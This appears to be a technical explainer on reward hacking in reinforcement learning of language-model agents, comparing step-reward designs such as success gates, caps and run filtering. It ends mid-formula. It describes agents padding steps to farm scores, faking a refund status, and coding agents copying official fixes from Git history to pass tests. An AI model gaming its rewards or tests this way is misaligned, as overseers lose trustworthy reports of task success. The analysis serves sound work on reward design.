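# Tying learned step rewards to verified task success in agent reinforcement learning

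## How agents farm learned step rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices behind high-reward attempts more likely. Developers now apply this method to language-model agents, which work through a task over many steps by searching, running code or clicking through web pages. A run is one complete attempt (papers also call it a trajectory or a rollout), and a step is a single thought, tool call or page action within the run.

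Reward can come from an outcome check or a process reward model (PRM). An outcome check, or verifier, is a program that tests whether the finished task succeeded, for example by running unit tests on a code patch, querying a database, or matching an answer against a key. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software agent's run earns an outcome reward of 1 if its final patch passes the verifier and 0 if it does not. A PRM is a learned model that scores each step, often a second language model instructed to judge. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash score every turn of a video-editing agent and averaged three votes.

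A learned scorer makes mistakes, and training pushes an agent to exploit any that raise its reward. Farming means raising the total step score in ways that do not raise the chance of real success. Farming is a form of reward hacking, which the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes as exploiting shortcuts that raise reward without completing the intended task.

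### Why developers want step scores at all

Training aims to maximise the return, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines as the cumulative reward over the whole run. If the only reward comes from the outcome check, every term in that sum is zero except the last. An agent may take eighty steps and learn only that the task failed. Working out which steps went wrong is the credit assignment problem, which Pan and colleagues attribute to this sparsity of rewards.

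In the video-editing experiment, outcome-only training raised the score on the longest task type, Fine Cut, by 0.05, while each of the three shorter task types gained at least 0.15. Fine Cut took the untrained model about 87 turns, and a judge rated 17% of those turns as good and 36% as bad. Training on the outcome alone gives every turn in a run the same credit, so it reinforces the bad turns in a decent run along with the good ones. Zhao and colleagues offer this mixture as a partial explanation for the smaller gain but do not claim to have proved it.

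Outcome-only training did worse in a smaller experiment. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions using at most one Wikipedia search. The agent that learned from outcomes alone gradually stopped searching and matched the right answer on 0% of validation questions. An agent that also earned reward for a working search and for finding the answer in the results scored 33%, and one that received separate credit for its search turn scored 50%. The paper's abstract reports 20 to 30% for the weaker methods, so the zero is probably not typical. The agent had little opportunity to farm the turn rewards because they came from fixed rules and it could search only once, whereas a PRM that scores an unlimited number of steps gives an agent more opportunity.

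The usual recipe adds the two kinds of reward together. With O for the outcome reward, a for a weight that the developer picks, and s for the score of each step:

R = O + a × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

Zeng and colleagues list half a dozen earlier tool-use projects that sum outcome and turn-level rewards in this way, with the weight set to one. Others vary the weight. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average of outcome and process reward and keeps the process part between 0 and 1, so that extra steps cannot add reward without limit.

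### Five runs of a refund agent

Suppose a web agent has to issue a customer's refund in a shop's back office, and the outcome check searches the order database for the refund. Here are five invented runs, with *a* = 0.1.

| Run | What happens | Steps | Outcome reward | Sum of step scores | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honest success, scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.30 |
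| B | Run A with 16 needless page reads, at 0.9 each, after the first step | 20 | 1 | 17.4 | 2.74 |
| C | 20 needless page reads at 0.9 each, no refund | 20 | 0 | 18.0 | 1.80 |
| D | Honest failure, scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| E | 2 steps at 0.9 each that fool the outcome check, no refund | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.18 |

Run C never issues the refund but still gets a higher reward than run A, which does. Each needless page read adds 0.09 to the reward, so twelve of them add more than passing the outcome check does.

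This can happen even when each individual score is reasonable. Opening the order page before acting is sensible, and a PRM may well give 0.9 to each careful-looking read. The error appears only in the total, where the twentieth read adds as much as the first. Subtracting 0.5 from every score, so that a mediocre step earns nothing, would not help, because each page read would still add 0.4 and the agent would still do best by reading more pages.

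Run E might, for instance, change the order's status to "refunded" without moving any money. Under plain addition, it earns slightly less than A because it is short and collects few step scores. This lower reward does not protect against E, because an agent that has learned E can pad it too. Sixteen needless reads would raise its reward to 2.62.

### From reward to advantage

Most recent systems do not reinforce a run by its raw reward. They use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples several runs on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

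Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The result is the run's advantage. Training makes the run's choices more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers to a mathematics prompt, three right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.6, so the right answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

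Of the five refund runs, A, B and E pass the check and C and D fail it. With outcome reward alone, each passing run gets an advantage of +0.82 and each failing run gets −1.22, using the population standard deviation of the five runs. Adding the step scores moves C above A and E, even though C failed and they passed. B now gets +1.57, C +0.43, A −0.18, E −0.33 and D −1.49. Training on this group would make the honest success less likely and C, the failed page-reading run, more likely.

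A known weakness of the group average is that a failed run can have a positive advantage. In *CoRPO* (2025), this happens whenever the run's reward exceeds the group mean, which is common early in training or on hard tasks, where most attempts fail and a slightly less bad failure can score above the mean. *CoRPO* argues that a failed run should never receive a positive signal. Not everyone agrees, because a failed run can contain good steps.

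*DeepSeekMath* also has a version of GRPO for step scores. It normalises the scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from that point to the end of the run. With this sum-form credit, an early page read in a run like C also gets credit for every later page read that scores above average.

### Why a small weight is not a small push

A developer worried about farming could lower a from the table's 0.1 to 0.001, so that step scores act as a tie-breaker. This weakens the step scores in groups where some runs pass and some fail, but not in groups where every run has the same outcome.

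Take such a group and write Sᵢ for the sum of step scores in run i. Every run's reward is O + a·Sᵢ, with the same O. Subtracting the mean removes O:

Rᵢ − mean(R) = a × (Sᵢ − mean(S))

The standard deviation of the rewards is a times the standard deviation of the sums. Divide one by the other and a disappears:

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean(S)) / std(S)

An all-failed group is a set of runs on one task, none of which passes the outcome check. If such a group has one run like C and three like D, their rewards are 1.80 and 0.22 with a = 0.1, and 0.018 and 0.0022 with a = 0.001. In both cases, the advantage is +1.73 for the page-reading run and −0.58 for each honest failure. In practice, trainers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is one millionth, a would have to drop to about 0.00000015 for the constant to halve C's advantage.

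Three groups of researchers have derived this cancellation separately, and they draw different lessons from it. Xu and colleagues present it as a benefit. When all runs in a group are correct, the outcome reward cannot distinguish between them, and differences in the process reward provide what they call a last-mile refinement signal. They draw the weight at random for each group, but by their formula the draw hardly matters when the outcomes agree. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, treat the cancellation as a warning about their own method. They limited an auxiliary reward to 0.05 in either direction, compared with a gap of 2 between answers that agreed with the majority and answers that did not. They then showed that in a unanimous group this small term produces advantages of ordinary size. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*,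 found the same with a penalty. They penalize a vision agent slightly for each unnecessary image crop, and prove that among correct runs that differ only in such crops, standard GRPO gives an advantage that does not depend on the size of the penalty.

Gwak and Ritter correctly add two qualifications. First, the weight generally does not cancel in a group with mixed outcomes, because the spread of outcomes also enters the denominator. Second, a full-size advantage does not guarantee a full-size parameter change, because clipping and other terms in the training objective also affect the update. The second point is little reassurance, though, because those terms apply both to runs that farm the step reward and to runs that don't, and they do not restore the small weight the developer chose.

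How much this matters depends on how often all the runs in a group pass or all fail. *PAPO* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on pass/fail outcomes alone, so a run had zero advantage exactly when it was in such a group. The share of runs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over training. With outcome-only reward, the model learns nothing from those groups, which is the usual argument for adding step scores. Once a developer adds them, the PRM alone determines the direction of learning in those groups.

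Two common variants of GRPO, as summarised in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), are DAPO, which discards groups in which all runs have the same reward, and Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Discarding groups only helps if the filter is applied to outcomes, since step scores will make the combined rewards differ. Leaving out the division restores the effect of the weight a, because the advantage becomes a × (Sᵢ − mean(S)) and shrinks along with a. It also stops the trainer from inflating small differences. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this change improved results where rewards were dense and noisy. But the advantage keeps its sign, so in the all-failed group above, training would still make the page-reading run more likely and the honest failures less likely, only more slowly.

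A third arrangement normalises outcome and step scores separately and then adds them with a coefficient. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, both do this. The coefficient then still sets the weight of the step scores when every attempt in a group fails. But normalising removes the original size of the score differences, so a PRM whose scores vary by 0.01 ends up with the same spread as one whose scores vary by 0.5.

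### Three kinds of farming

Runs C, B and E stand for different problems, and a rule that deals with one can leave the others alone.

The first kind of farming happens in failed runs, as in C. The clearest case among agents is the video-editing experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 50 updates with the step scores at a fixed weight of 0.5. The process reward kept climbing, while the outcome reward began to fall after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a result. By the end it made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes alone, and 44% of its runs hit a budget limit before finishing, compared with 0.3%. Its overall score was 0.334, compared with 0.413 for the outcome-only agent.

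Some of that activity appears to have been useful. The same agent looked at far more of the footage and beat the outcome-only agent on Fine Cut, 0.239 to 0.201. The researchers suggest that the scores rewarded good habits, which the agent then overused until it ran out of budget. This explanation fits run C well, because opening with a single page read is also a good habit.

An agent can easily collect step rewards in a failed run by repeating actions. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that when a judge looks for repeated attempts to fix and retry, an agent can mislead it by rerunning the same test command several times without getting closer to solving the task. Mathematics models have collapsed during training when step scores were added, and one software agent began repeating its search commands.

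Farming in successful runs, as in run B, is harder to notice because the success rate can stay the same. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes step inflation, in which models split simple operations into many small sub-steps so that a larger fraction of their steps count as correct. The reward there used the average step score, which padding can raise when the filler scores better than the real work. This is why run B averages 0.87 and run A only 0.75. Models can also exploit an average by taking fewer steps. In another *ScalePRM* configuration, they collapsed a whole solution into one step, so a single correct step earned the maximum reward.

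Padding also occurs without step scores. Peng and colleagues tested each image crop that their vision agent made before reinforcement learning, checking whether the model needed the crop and whether it used the returned pixels. Only 10 to 12% of calls passed both tests, and about two thirds of the credit from an outcome reward would go to calls that passed neither. An outcome reward gives A and B the same reward, so it does not penalize padding that is already there. Adding step scores gives B more than twice A's reward.

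In the remaining kind of farming, the agent fools the outcome check, as in E. Coding agents have done this without a PRM. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on a Django bug used Git to retrieve the official fix from the repository's history and modified the target function to match. Another copied the missing code from a build folder. The tests passed. In a controlled experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that a faulty verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model was already exploiting the verifier in more than half of its answers when the experiment began, so the results are evidence of how fast GRPO spreads an exploit but give little evidence of how often agents discover one.

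In E, the outcome check itself is wrong, so any rule that relies on it to decide which steps to reward inherits the error. In B and C, the check is right but the step scores are misleading.

### Blocking and delaying

A rule blocks a kind of farming if that farming no longer raises reward, however long training lasts. If the farming still raises reward but the agent finds it later or earns less from it, the rule delays it. Arithmetic is enough to tell the two apart, by computing the reward of the honest run and the farmed run under the rule, then recomputing as the farmed run gets longer.

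Lowering the weight a means that run C needs more page reads to earn more than run A. At a = 0.05, A earns 1.15 and C earns 0.90 with twenty page reads, so the honest success is ahead. But nothing limits C to twenty reads, and with 26 it earns 1.17. At a = 0.01, C needs 115 reads to overtake A. A lower weight therefore delays this farming, and the length of the delay depends on how many steps the agent may take. Lowering the weight never puts A ahead of run B, because B earns more than A for any a above zero. In groups where every run has the same outcome, a lower weight does not even delay farming, because the weight cancels.

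*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a more general definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, in which a training reward is hackable if one policy can earn more of it than another while doing worse on the true reward. An agent that always produces C and one that always produces A meet that condition under plain addition. However, the definition only classifies the whole reward as hackable or not, and a developer choosing between rules needs to know which kind of farming each rule stops.

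Researchers disagree about where to intervene. Some keep the PRM and tie its rewards to task success. The simplest way is a success gate, which counts step scores only in runs that pass the outcome check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation, as an example. A cap limits how much step scores can add relative to the outcome reward. Peng and colleagues use both, rewarding useful image crops only in correct runs and limiting that reward so that every correct run outranks every wrong one. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 method, PURE, keeps the step scores but uses min-form credit, which values a step by the lowest score that follows it instead of the usual sum. Zeng and colleagues report that Cheng's group argues for this because summing leads models to chase high-scoring steps and verbose thinking at the expense of solving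 the problem. *PRPO* (2026) agrees that using the minimum can prevent collapse but objects that it discards most of what the PRM provides.

Other researchers think the scorer itself should be fixed or removed instead. PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) keeps updating the PRM during training, using the agent's own runs and their outcomes. Pu et al. (2026) argue that long tasks need no step scores if the agent explores widely enough. Sullivan and Koller (2025) argue that GRPO with outcome reward already contains an implicit process reward.

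Xu and colleagues raise a different objection to the gate. They reward verified intermediate work whether or not the run ends in a valid answer, because outcome reward alone does not distinguish a partly useful failure from a worthless one. Their step scores come from fixed checks, such as whether a quoted passage appears in the source, which are harder to farm than a learned judge's scores. Still, their objection applies to any gate. Run D did three reasonable things before it failed, and a gate gives it no reward for them.

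## Paying for steps only when the task succeeds

A success gate gives run D no reward for its three reasonable steps, but it also gives run C no reward for its twenty page reads. The rule multiplies a run's step reward by its outcome. With O for the outcome reward (1 or 0), S for the run's step score and w for a weight that the developer picks:

R = O × (1 + w × S)

A run that fails the outcome check gets a reward of 0, regardless of its step scores. A run that passes gets 1 + w × S, the same as under plain addition, where S is either the sum or the average of the step scores. With w = 0.1, the five refund runs get the following rewards:

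| Run | Plain addition | Gate, summed scores | Gate, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest success | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.075 |
| B, padded success | 2.74 | 2.74 | 1.087 |
| C, page reads, no refund | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| D, honest failure | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| E, fools the outcome check | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.09 |

C's reward drops from 1.80 to 0 and would stay there even after a thousand page reads. The gate therefore blocks farming in failed runs, whereas a lower weight would only delay it.

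The gate doesn't stop padding from raising the reward in successful runs. With summed scores, each needless read adds 0.09 to B's reward, just as it did without a gate. Averaging limits the gain. Each filler step scores 0.9, so B's average can't exceed 0.9, and padding can raise its reward only from 1.075 to just under 1.09. B still earns more than A, and E now earns the most of all five because the gate relies on a success check that can be wrong.

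B's lead of 0.012 matters despite its size, because w cancels when every run in a group passes, just as a did under plain addition. In a group with one run like B and three like A, B's advantage is +1.73 and each A run's is −0.58, whether the developer sums the scores or averages them.

### The case for a gate

A gate never gives a failed run a positive advantage. As long as step scores are not negative, no reward in the group is below 0, so the group's mean is at least 0 and a failed run cannot be above it. *CoRPO* argues for this property, and the gate provides it without any change to GRPO. (If step scores can be negative, the developer has to keep w × S above −1, or a success could earn less than a failure.)

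The gate also makes the PRM's mistakes on failed runs harmless, and scorers seem to make many mistakes there. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that wrong solutions to mathematics problems often contain several correct steps, which inflate their average score. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) trained a model on problems that end in a claim to prove, and used a language model to score the reasoning from 1 to 5. Without a gate, 34.2% of the wrong answers scored 3 or more. A model can copy the claim as its conclusion, put invalid steps before it, and still score well with a judge that rewards fluent structure.

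Step scores are still useful when they count only if the task succeeds, because some successes are better than others. Ye and colleagues had Claude review 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct ones. In one coin-weighing puzzle, the model began by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which could not balance even if all four were genuine. Its deductions from that weighing were worthless, yet its final answer of two weighings matched the key. An outcome reward gives this solution the same score as a sound one, whereas a gated step score can rate the sound one higher.

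### A gated reward for code

The most detailed test of a gate comes from code generation. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, first trained a reward model to judge reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning for a coding problem, then an improved version and a version with a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a missing logical link. The reward model learned to score the better of two versions higher. It gives the reasoning as a whole one score between 0 and 1, so it is not strictly a PRM, and extra steps do not automatically raise the score.

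Their training method, consistency-gated GRPO (CG-GRPO), adds three terms:

R = R_format + R_outcome + [R_outcome = 1] × R_process

The format term is 1 if the response puts its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. The outcome term and the bracket are each 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the process score counts only when the program passes. A well-formatted program that fails gets 1, and one that passes gets between 2 and 3. Apart from the format term, this is the success gate with w = 1.

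Suppose four sampled programs all pass, with process scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Without the process term, each earns a reward of 2, so every advantage is 0. Adding the process scores raises the rewards to between 2.3 and 2.6 and gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, which provide a learning signal. Fan and colleagues count this as a key benefit of the method.

The same signal makes two working programs less likely, which helps only if the process scores rank the four programs correctly. To test the reward model, the researchers built a benchmark of 219 pairs, each with one sound and one flawed piece of reasoning. The model picked the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7%, so the task is hard.

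This ranking was fallible, but it still improved results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% across nine coding scores before training, 54.9% after GRPO with format and outcome rewards, and 58.5% with the gated process reward. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the gated reward beat GRPO by 9.8 points on easy problems and 5.7 on medium ones, and tied on hard ones.

Two ablations tested the gate over the first 500 training steps. One added the process score to every program's reward, and the other multiplied it by the share of tests passed. Both did worse on LiveCodeBench than the strict gate, and plain addition did worst. Under plain addition, the process score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate as performance improved. These two runs are the clearest evidence that a gate prevents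 farming, because they shared a reward model and differed in how the reward used its score.

The choice of scorer still mattered with the gate in place. When the researchers kept the gate but replaced the scorer with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing general-purpose reward model, results on LiveCodeBench were worse. The model trained with the gated reward also showed no sign of padding, writing 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the one trained with outcome reward. This is probably due more to the scorer than to the gate, since the scorer's training pairs taught it to give redundant steps lower scores.

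The method also helped Qwen3-4B, which reached 36.1% on LiveCodeBench against 32.5% with GRPO. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% against 48.0%. Part of that gain comes from AIME 2024, where the difference between 33.3% and 26.7% is two problems out of 30. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and used no tools. Each wrote its reasoning and answer in one response of at most about 4,000 tokens, so *ReCode* offers no direct evidence on agents that take eighty steps.

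The ablation in *H²R* points the same way but is much smaller. A correct proof receives a reward of 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for judged reasoning, and an incorrect proof receives 0. On 46 test problems, this hard gate reached 45.65% accuracy (about 21 solved), compared with 41.30% (about 19) for a softer gate and 39.13% (about 18) with no gate. The gate also depends on a learned judge, because a language model decides whether each proof is correct.

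### A gate on a search agent

Verma's (2026) practitioner's book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a gate on an agent that does use tools. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma first rewarded only correct answers, then switched to a weighted sum of five terms. The main term was F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. A bonus rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages, and three penalties covered the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Ordinary code computed all five terms, so the agent had no learned scorer to exploit.

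The agent still earned more reward while getting worse at the task. Around step 500 of training, it answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. By then it was making about one search per question and scoring about 88% for grounding its answers in the results. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that a length limit was cutting off responses and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

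Changing the weights would not have helped, Verma argues, because each behaviour term paid out independently of the answer, and the agent would have found another mix of easy points. Verma multiplied the four behaviour terms by a function of correctness instead:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behaviour terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the hacking stopped and that the agent got its best results with this reward.

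Verma's own ablations support a weaker claim. A later run without the gate performed worse but did not collapse, and Verma concludes that gating improves learning but does not determine whether a run collapses. A run with F1 as its only reward did collapse, after the agent began flooding the search tool with queries. This is a reason to keep behaviour rewards in some form. The size of any gain is uncertain, because two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found the cause of the difference.

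One of Verma's arguments for a smooth gate does not hold. Verma claims that a hard switch between 0 and 1 disrupts training because it makes the reward non-differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. It uses the reward as a number to weight the model's choices, and *ReCode* trained well with a hard switch. Verma's better argument is that a smooth gate gives a nearly correct answer some credit for being grounded.

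Verma's gate also turns off the penalties when the answer is wrong. A failed run with forty repeated searches gets a reward of 0, the same as a failed run with one. A developer who wants to discourage wasted tool calls in failed runs has to apply those penalties outside the gate.

Verma also warns that if F1 is close to 0 on almost every run, the gate almost always blocks the behaviour terms, and the agent has as little to learn from as it would without step rewards. Verma recommends starting such an agent with supervised examples, partial credit or easier tasks, and adding the gate once the agent succeeds on a meaningful fraction of runs.

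### Trading success for style

The gate ranks every passing run above every failing one. Within a single run, this means that matching some of the reference steps cannot make up for a wrong final answer, which *StructReward* (2026) presents as a protection of its gated step reward for multimodal reasoning. But training raises the average reward over many runs, and an agent can raise its average by succeeding less often and scoring higher when it does succeed.

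Let p be an agent's success rate and s the average step score of its successful runs, with scores between 0 and 1. Its failures earn nothing, so its average reward is:

p × (1 + w × s)

With w = 1, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time with s = 0.1 receives an average reward of 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time with s = 1 receives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Training would favour the second agent, although it fails twice as often.

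To find how far the success rate can fall, give the rival agent the best possible step score, 1. If it succeeds at rate q, it earns q × (1 + w). Setting this equal to the first agent's reward and solving for q gives:

q = p × (1 + w × s) / (1 + w)

An agent with a success rate below q cannot make up the difference with any step score. In the example, q is 0.88 / 2 = 0.44, so an agent that succeeds 44% of the time can tie with one that succeeds 80% of the time. A smaller weight raises q, to 73% at w = 0.1 and 79% at w = 0.01. For a given p and w, q is lowest when the first agent has s = 0, which gives q = p / (1 + w). A developer willing to lose at most 1% of successes in exchange for higher step scores therefore needs a w of about 0.01 or less.

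Published gates use much larger weights. *ReCode* sets w = 1, so in the worst case the success rate could halve without reducing the reward. In *H²R*, the judge's lowest mark is 1 rather than 0, so a correct answer receives between 0.7 and 1, and the success rate could fall by 30% without reducing the reward. *StructReward* gives 0.25 for a correct answer and up to 0.75 more for matching the reference steps, and consistency can raise the step-matching reward by up to 15%. If its step terms run from 0 to 1, a correct answer can receive anything from 0.25 to 1.11. An agent with perfect steps could then match the reward of an agent with the lowest step scores while succeeding less than a quarter as often.

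Summed scores have no maximum, so they provide no floor. In the refund example with w = 0.1, an agent that always produces run A earns 1.30 on average. An agent that attempts run B earns 2.74 when it succeeds, so it earns more on average if it succeeds more than 47% of the time. Padding could plausibly push the success rate below that, because page reads use up the step budget, as gathering evidence did for the ungated video-editing agent of Zhao and colleagues.

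These figures show what the reward permits. Success will fall in practice only if the agent finds a habit that raises step scores and also causes failures. In *ReCode*, better reasoning and working code went together, and accuracy rose despite the large weight. The risk is greater in long tasks with limited steps, where actions that look careful can use up steps needed to finish. GRPO may increase this risk, because a small w gives no protection in groups where every run passes.

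### Padding when the answer is already right

When almost every run passes, the gate is almost always open and the step scores decide which runs training reinforces. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a task very close to this situation in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They gave a model access rules, a request such as an intern's attempt to email personal data, and the decision to allow or block it, and the model had to explain the decision in two to four sentences.

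The researchers chose this task because a program can compute the true quality of an explanation. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, which makes 124,416 possible requests. The program checks them all to find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. An explanation's true score combines precision, the share of cited features that appear in at least one of these sets, with recall, the share of a single set that the explanation cites.

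They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps on imperfect versions of this score while the program recorded the true one. One version, the sufficiency score, measured how far the cited features together fix the decision, and citing an irrelevant feature never lowers it. On 96 held-out cases, the sufficiency score ended at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run with a different random seed, true quality ended at 0.639. Training on the true score instead raised quality to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs, so the model could learn the task when the score was right.

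The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and received a perfect sufficiency score. The explanations also got shorter, from 65 to 57 words in the first run, so a developer who watched only response length would have missed the padding. A second generous score, which measured recall and ignored precision, had the same effect, ending at 0.974 while true quality fell to 0.692.

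Another experiment gave a reward only for the correct decision word. Because the prompt already contained the decision, nearly every explanation stated it correctly, and the reward reached its maximum almost immediately. In 137 of the 150 steps, every run in the group received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps.

None of these experiments used a success gate, so applying their results to gates is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If nearly every run passes, R = 1 + w × S ranks the runs in the same order as S, and GRPO then cancels w. A gate on the decision word would therefore have left the sufficiency score determining how runs ranked, and would probably have led to the same padding.

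The result replicated in direction, but the effect was smaller. In ten further training runs on a second software implementation, with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, training on the sufficiency score always produced lower true quality than training on the true score. The gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten runs, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiments. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller gap, including the size of the trained adapter and numerical precision, but none accounted for it. The gap did depend on the model's starting ability. More initial training for Phi-3.5-mini widened it from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087, so a more capable agent may pad more.

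All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, and all the damage came from one type of task, explaining access decisions. The researchers also trained on real, publicly available access policies, but the explanations were too easy for the experiment to measure any damage. Multi-step tool use might produce less padding because each extra step takes time, or more padding because an agent has more room for it.

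Training on an imperfect score did not always lead to padding. When the researchers had Claude Haiku identify the cited features and kept the precision term, true quality reached 0.865, the same as with training on the exact score. They recommend adding a precision term to any score that would otherwise reward coverage. For the refund agent, S could be the share of steps that the task needed. Run A would then score 1 and run B 0.2, and with w = 0.1 they would earn 1.10 and 1.02. Run A, the honest run, would therefore earn more, but only if the scorer can detect a needless page read, which the PRM in the example cannot do.

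They also recommend testing a score before training on it, by measuring how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The sufficiency score did so 20.8% of the time. For a gated reward, a developer should run this test on pairs of successful runs, since step scores count only in those runs.

### Choosing runs instead of paying for steps

Ye and colleagues use step scores only to decide which solutions to train on. Their method, PROF, samples more solutions than it needs and separates the correct from the incorrect. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores, and either a random selection of the incorrect ones or those with the lowest scores. It then balances the two groups as far as it can and trains with GRPO on the outcome reward alone.

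PROF outperformed a blend that added the average step score to the outcome reward. Trained with the blend, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote increasingly long solutions, with verbose, repetitive steps that raised its average score. Its accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for ordinary GRPO and 51.7% for PROF. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 15.7% with the blend, 23.6% with GRPO, and 25.4% with PROF when it filtered only the correct solutions by score. Filtering the incorrect solutions by score as well lowered PROF's accuracy to 22.7%.

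Xu and colleagues object that a gate ignores useful work in failed runs, and the comparison between filters is relevant here. Filtering only the correct solutions by score helped more than filtering only the incorrect ones. In these experiments, the step scores were therefore useful mostly for telling good successes from bad ones, and a gate preserves that use. This evidence comes entirely from mathematics, where a failed solution may contain less useful work than an agent's failed run.

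PROF's filter is not very accurate. When it discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions, it removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct solutions from PROF and 8% of those from GRPO. PROF also uses more computation, because the trainer generates solutions that it then discards.

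Filtering does protect groups in which every run passes. All the remaining runs have the same outcome reward, so their advantages are 0 and the step scores have no effect on the agent. However, filtering also loses the extra learning signal that *ReCode* gains from these groups.

In mixed groups, the agent can still gain by padding. Suppose PROF keeps four of the five refund runs, two that pass and two that fail. Runs E and B have the highest average scores among the passing runs, 0.90 and 0.87, so PROF discards the honest success A and trains the agent toward E and B. Ye and colleagues partly guard against this by lowering the score of any solution that has only one step or exceeds a set number of steps. With a limit below twenty steps and a large enough deduction, A would replace B, but the agent could still gain by padding up to the limit.

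## Limiting how much step rewards can add

A success gate gives every failed run a reward of 0, so the agent cannot learn which failures came close. A cap keeps that information by counting step scores in both failed and successful runs, but it limits how much they can add so that an agent cannot make up for failing the task by taking more steps.

This matters most on hard tasks, where nearly every run fails. Suppose a failed run clicks around at random and scores 0.2 on each of its four steps. The gate treats it the same as run D, whereas a capped reward can rank D higher and move the agent toward what D did well, even before the agent has ever issued a refund. On this view, run C is a problem because nothing limits the sum of its scores, and a developer can limit that sum and still use the scores.

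### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced two caps in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* after PRM scores had damaged a model they were training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which, unlike GRPO, compares each point in a run with a second model's estimate of the reward still to come. They weighted a correct answer at 5 and the PRM's scores at 1, which corresponds to a = 0.2.

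With the raw scores added, the model learned to write many short, empty steps, until some were a single word or an emoji. In one solution, a step that read "Step ready" scored 0.12. Even that low score was positive, so each empty step raised the total, which reached 146.42.

The PRM's training labels help explain why it did not penalize filler steps. To label a step, the researchers sampled eight continuations from that point and called the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. A filler step usually leaves the right answer as reachable as before, so this method would tend to label it correct.

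Clip sets a threshold h and gives a step with score sₖ the reward:

rₖ = min(sₖ − h, 0)

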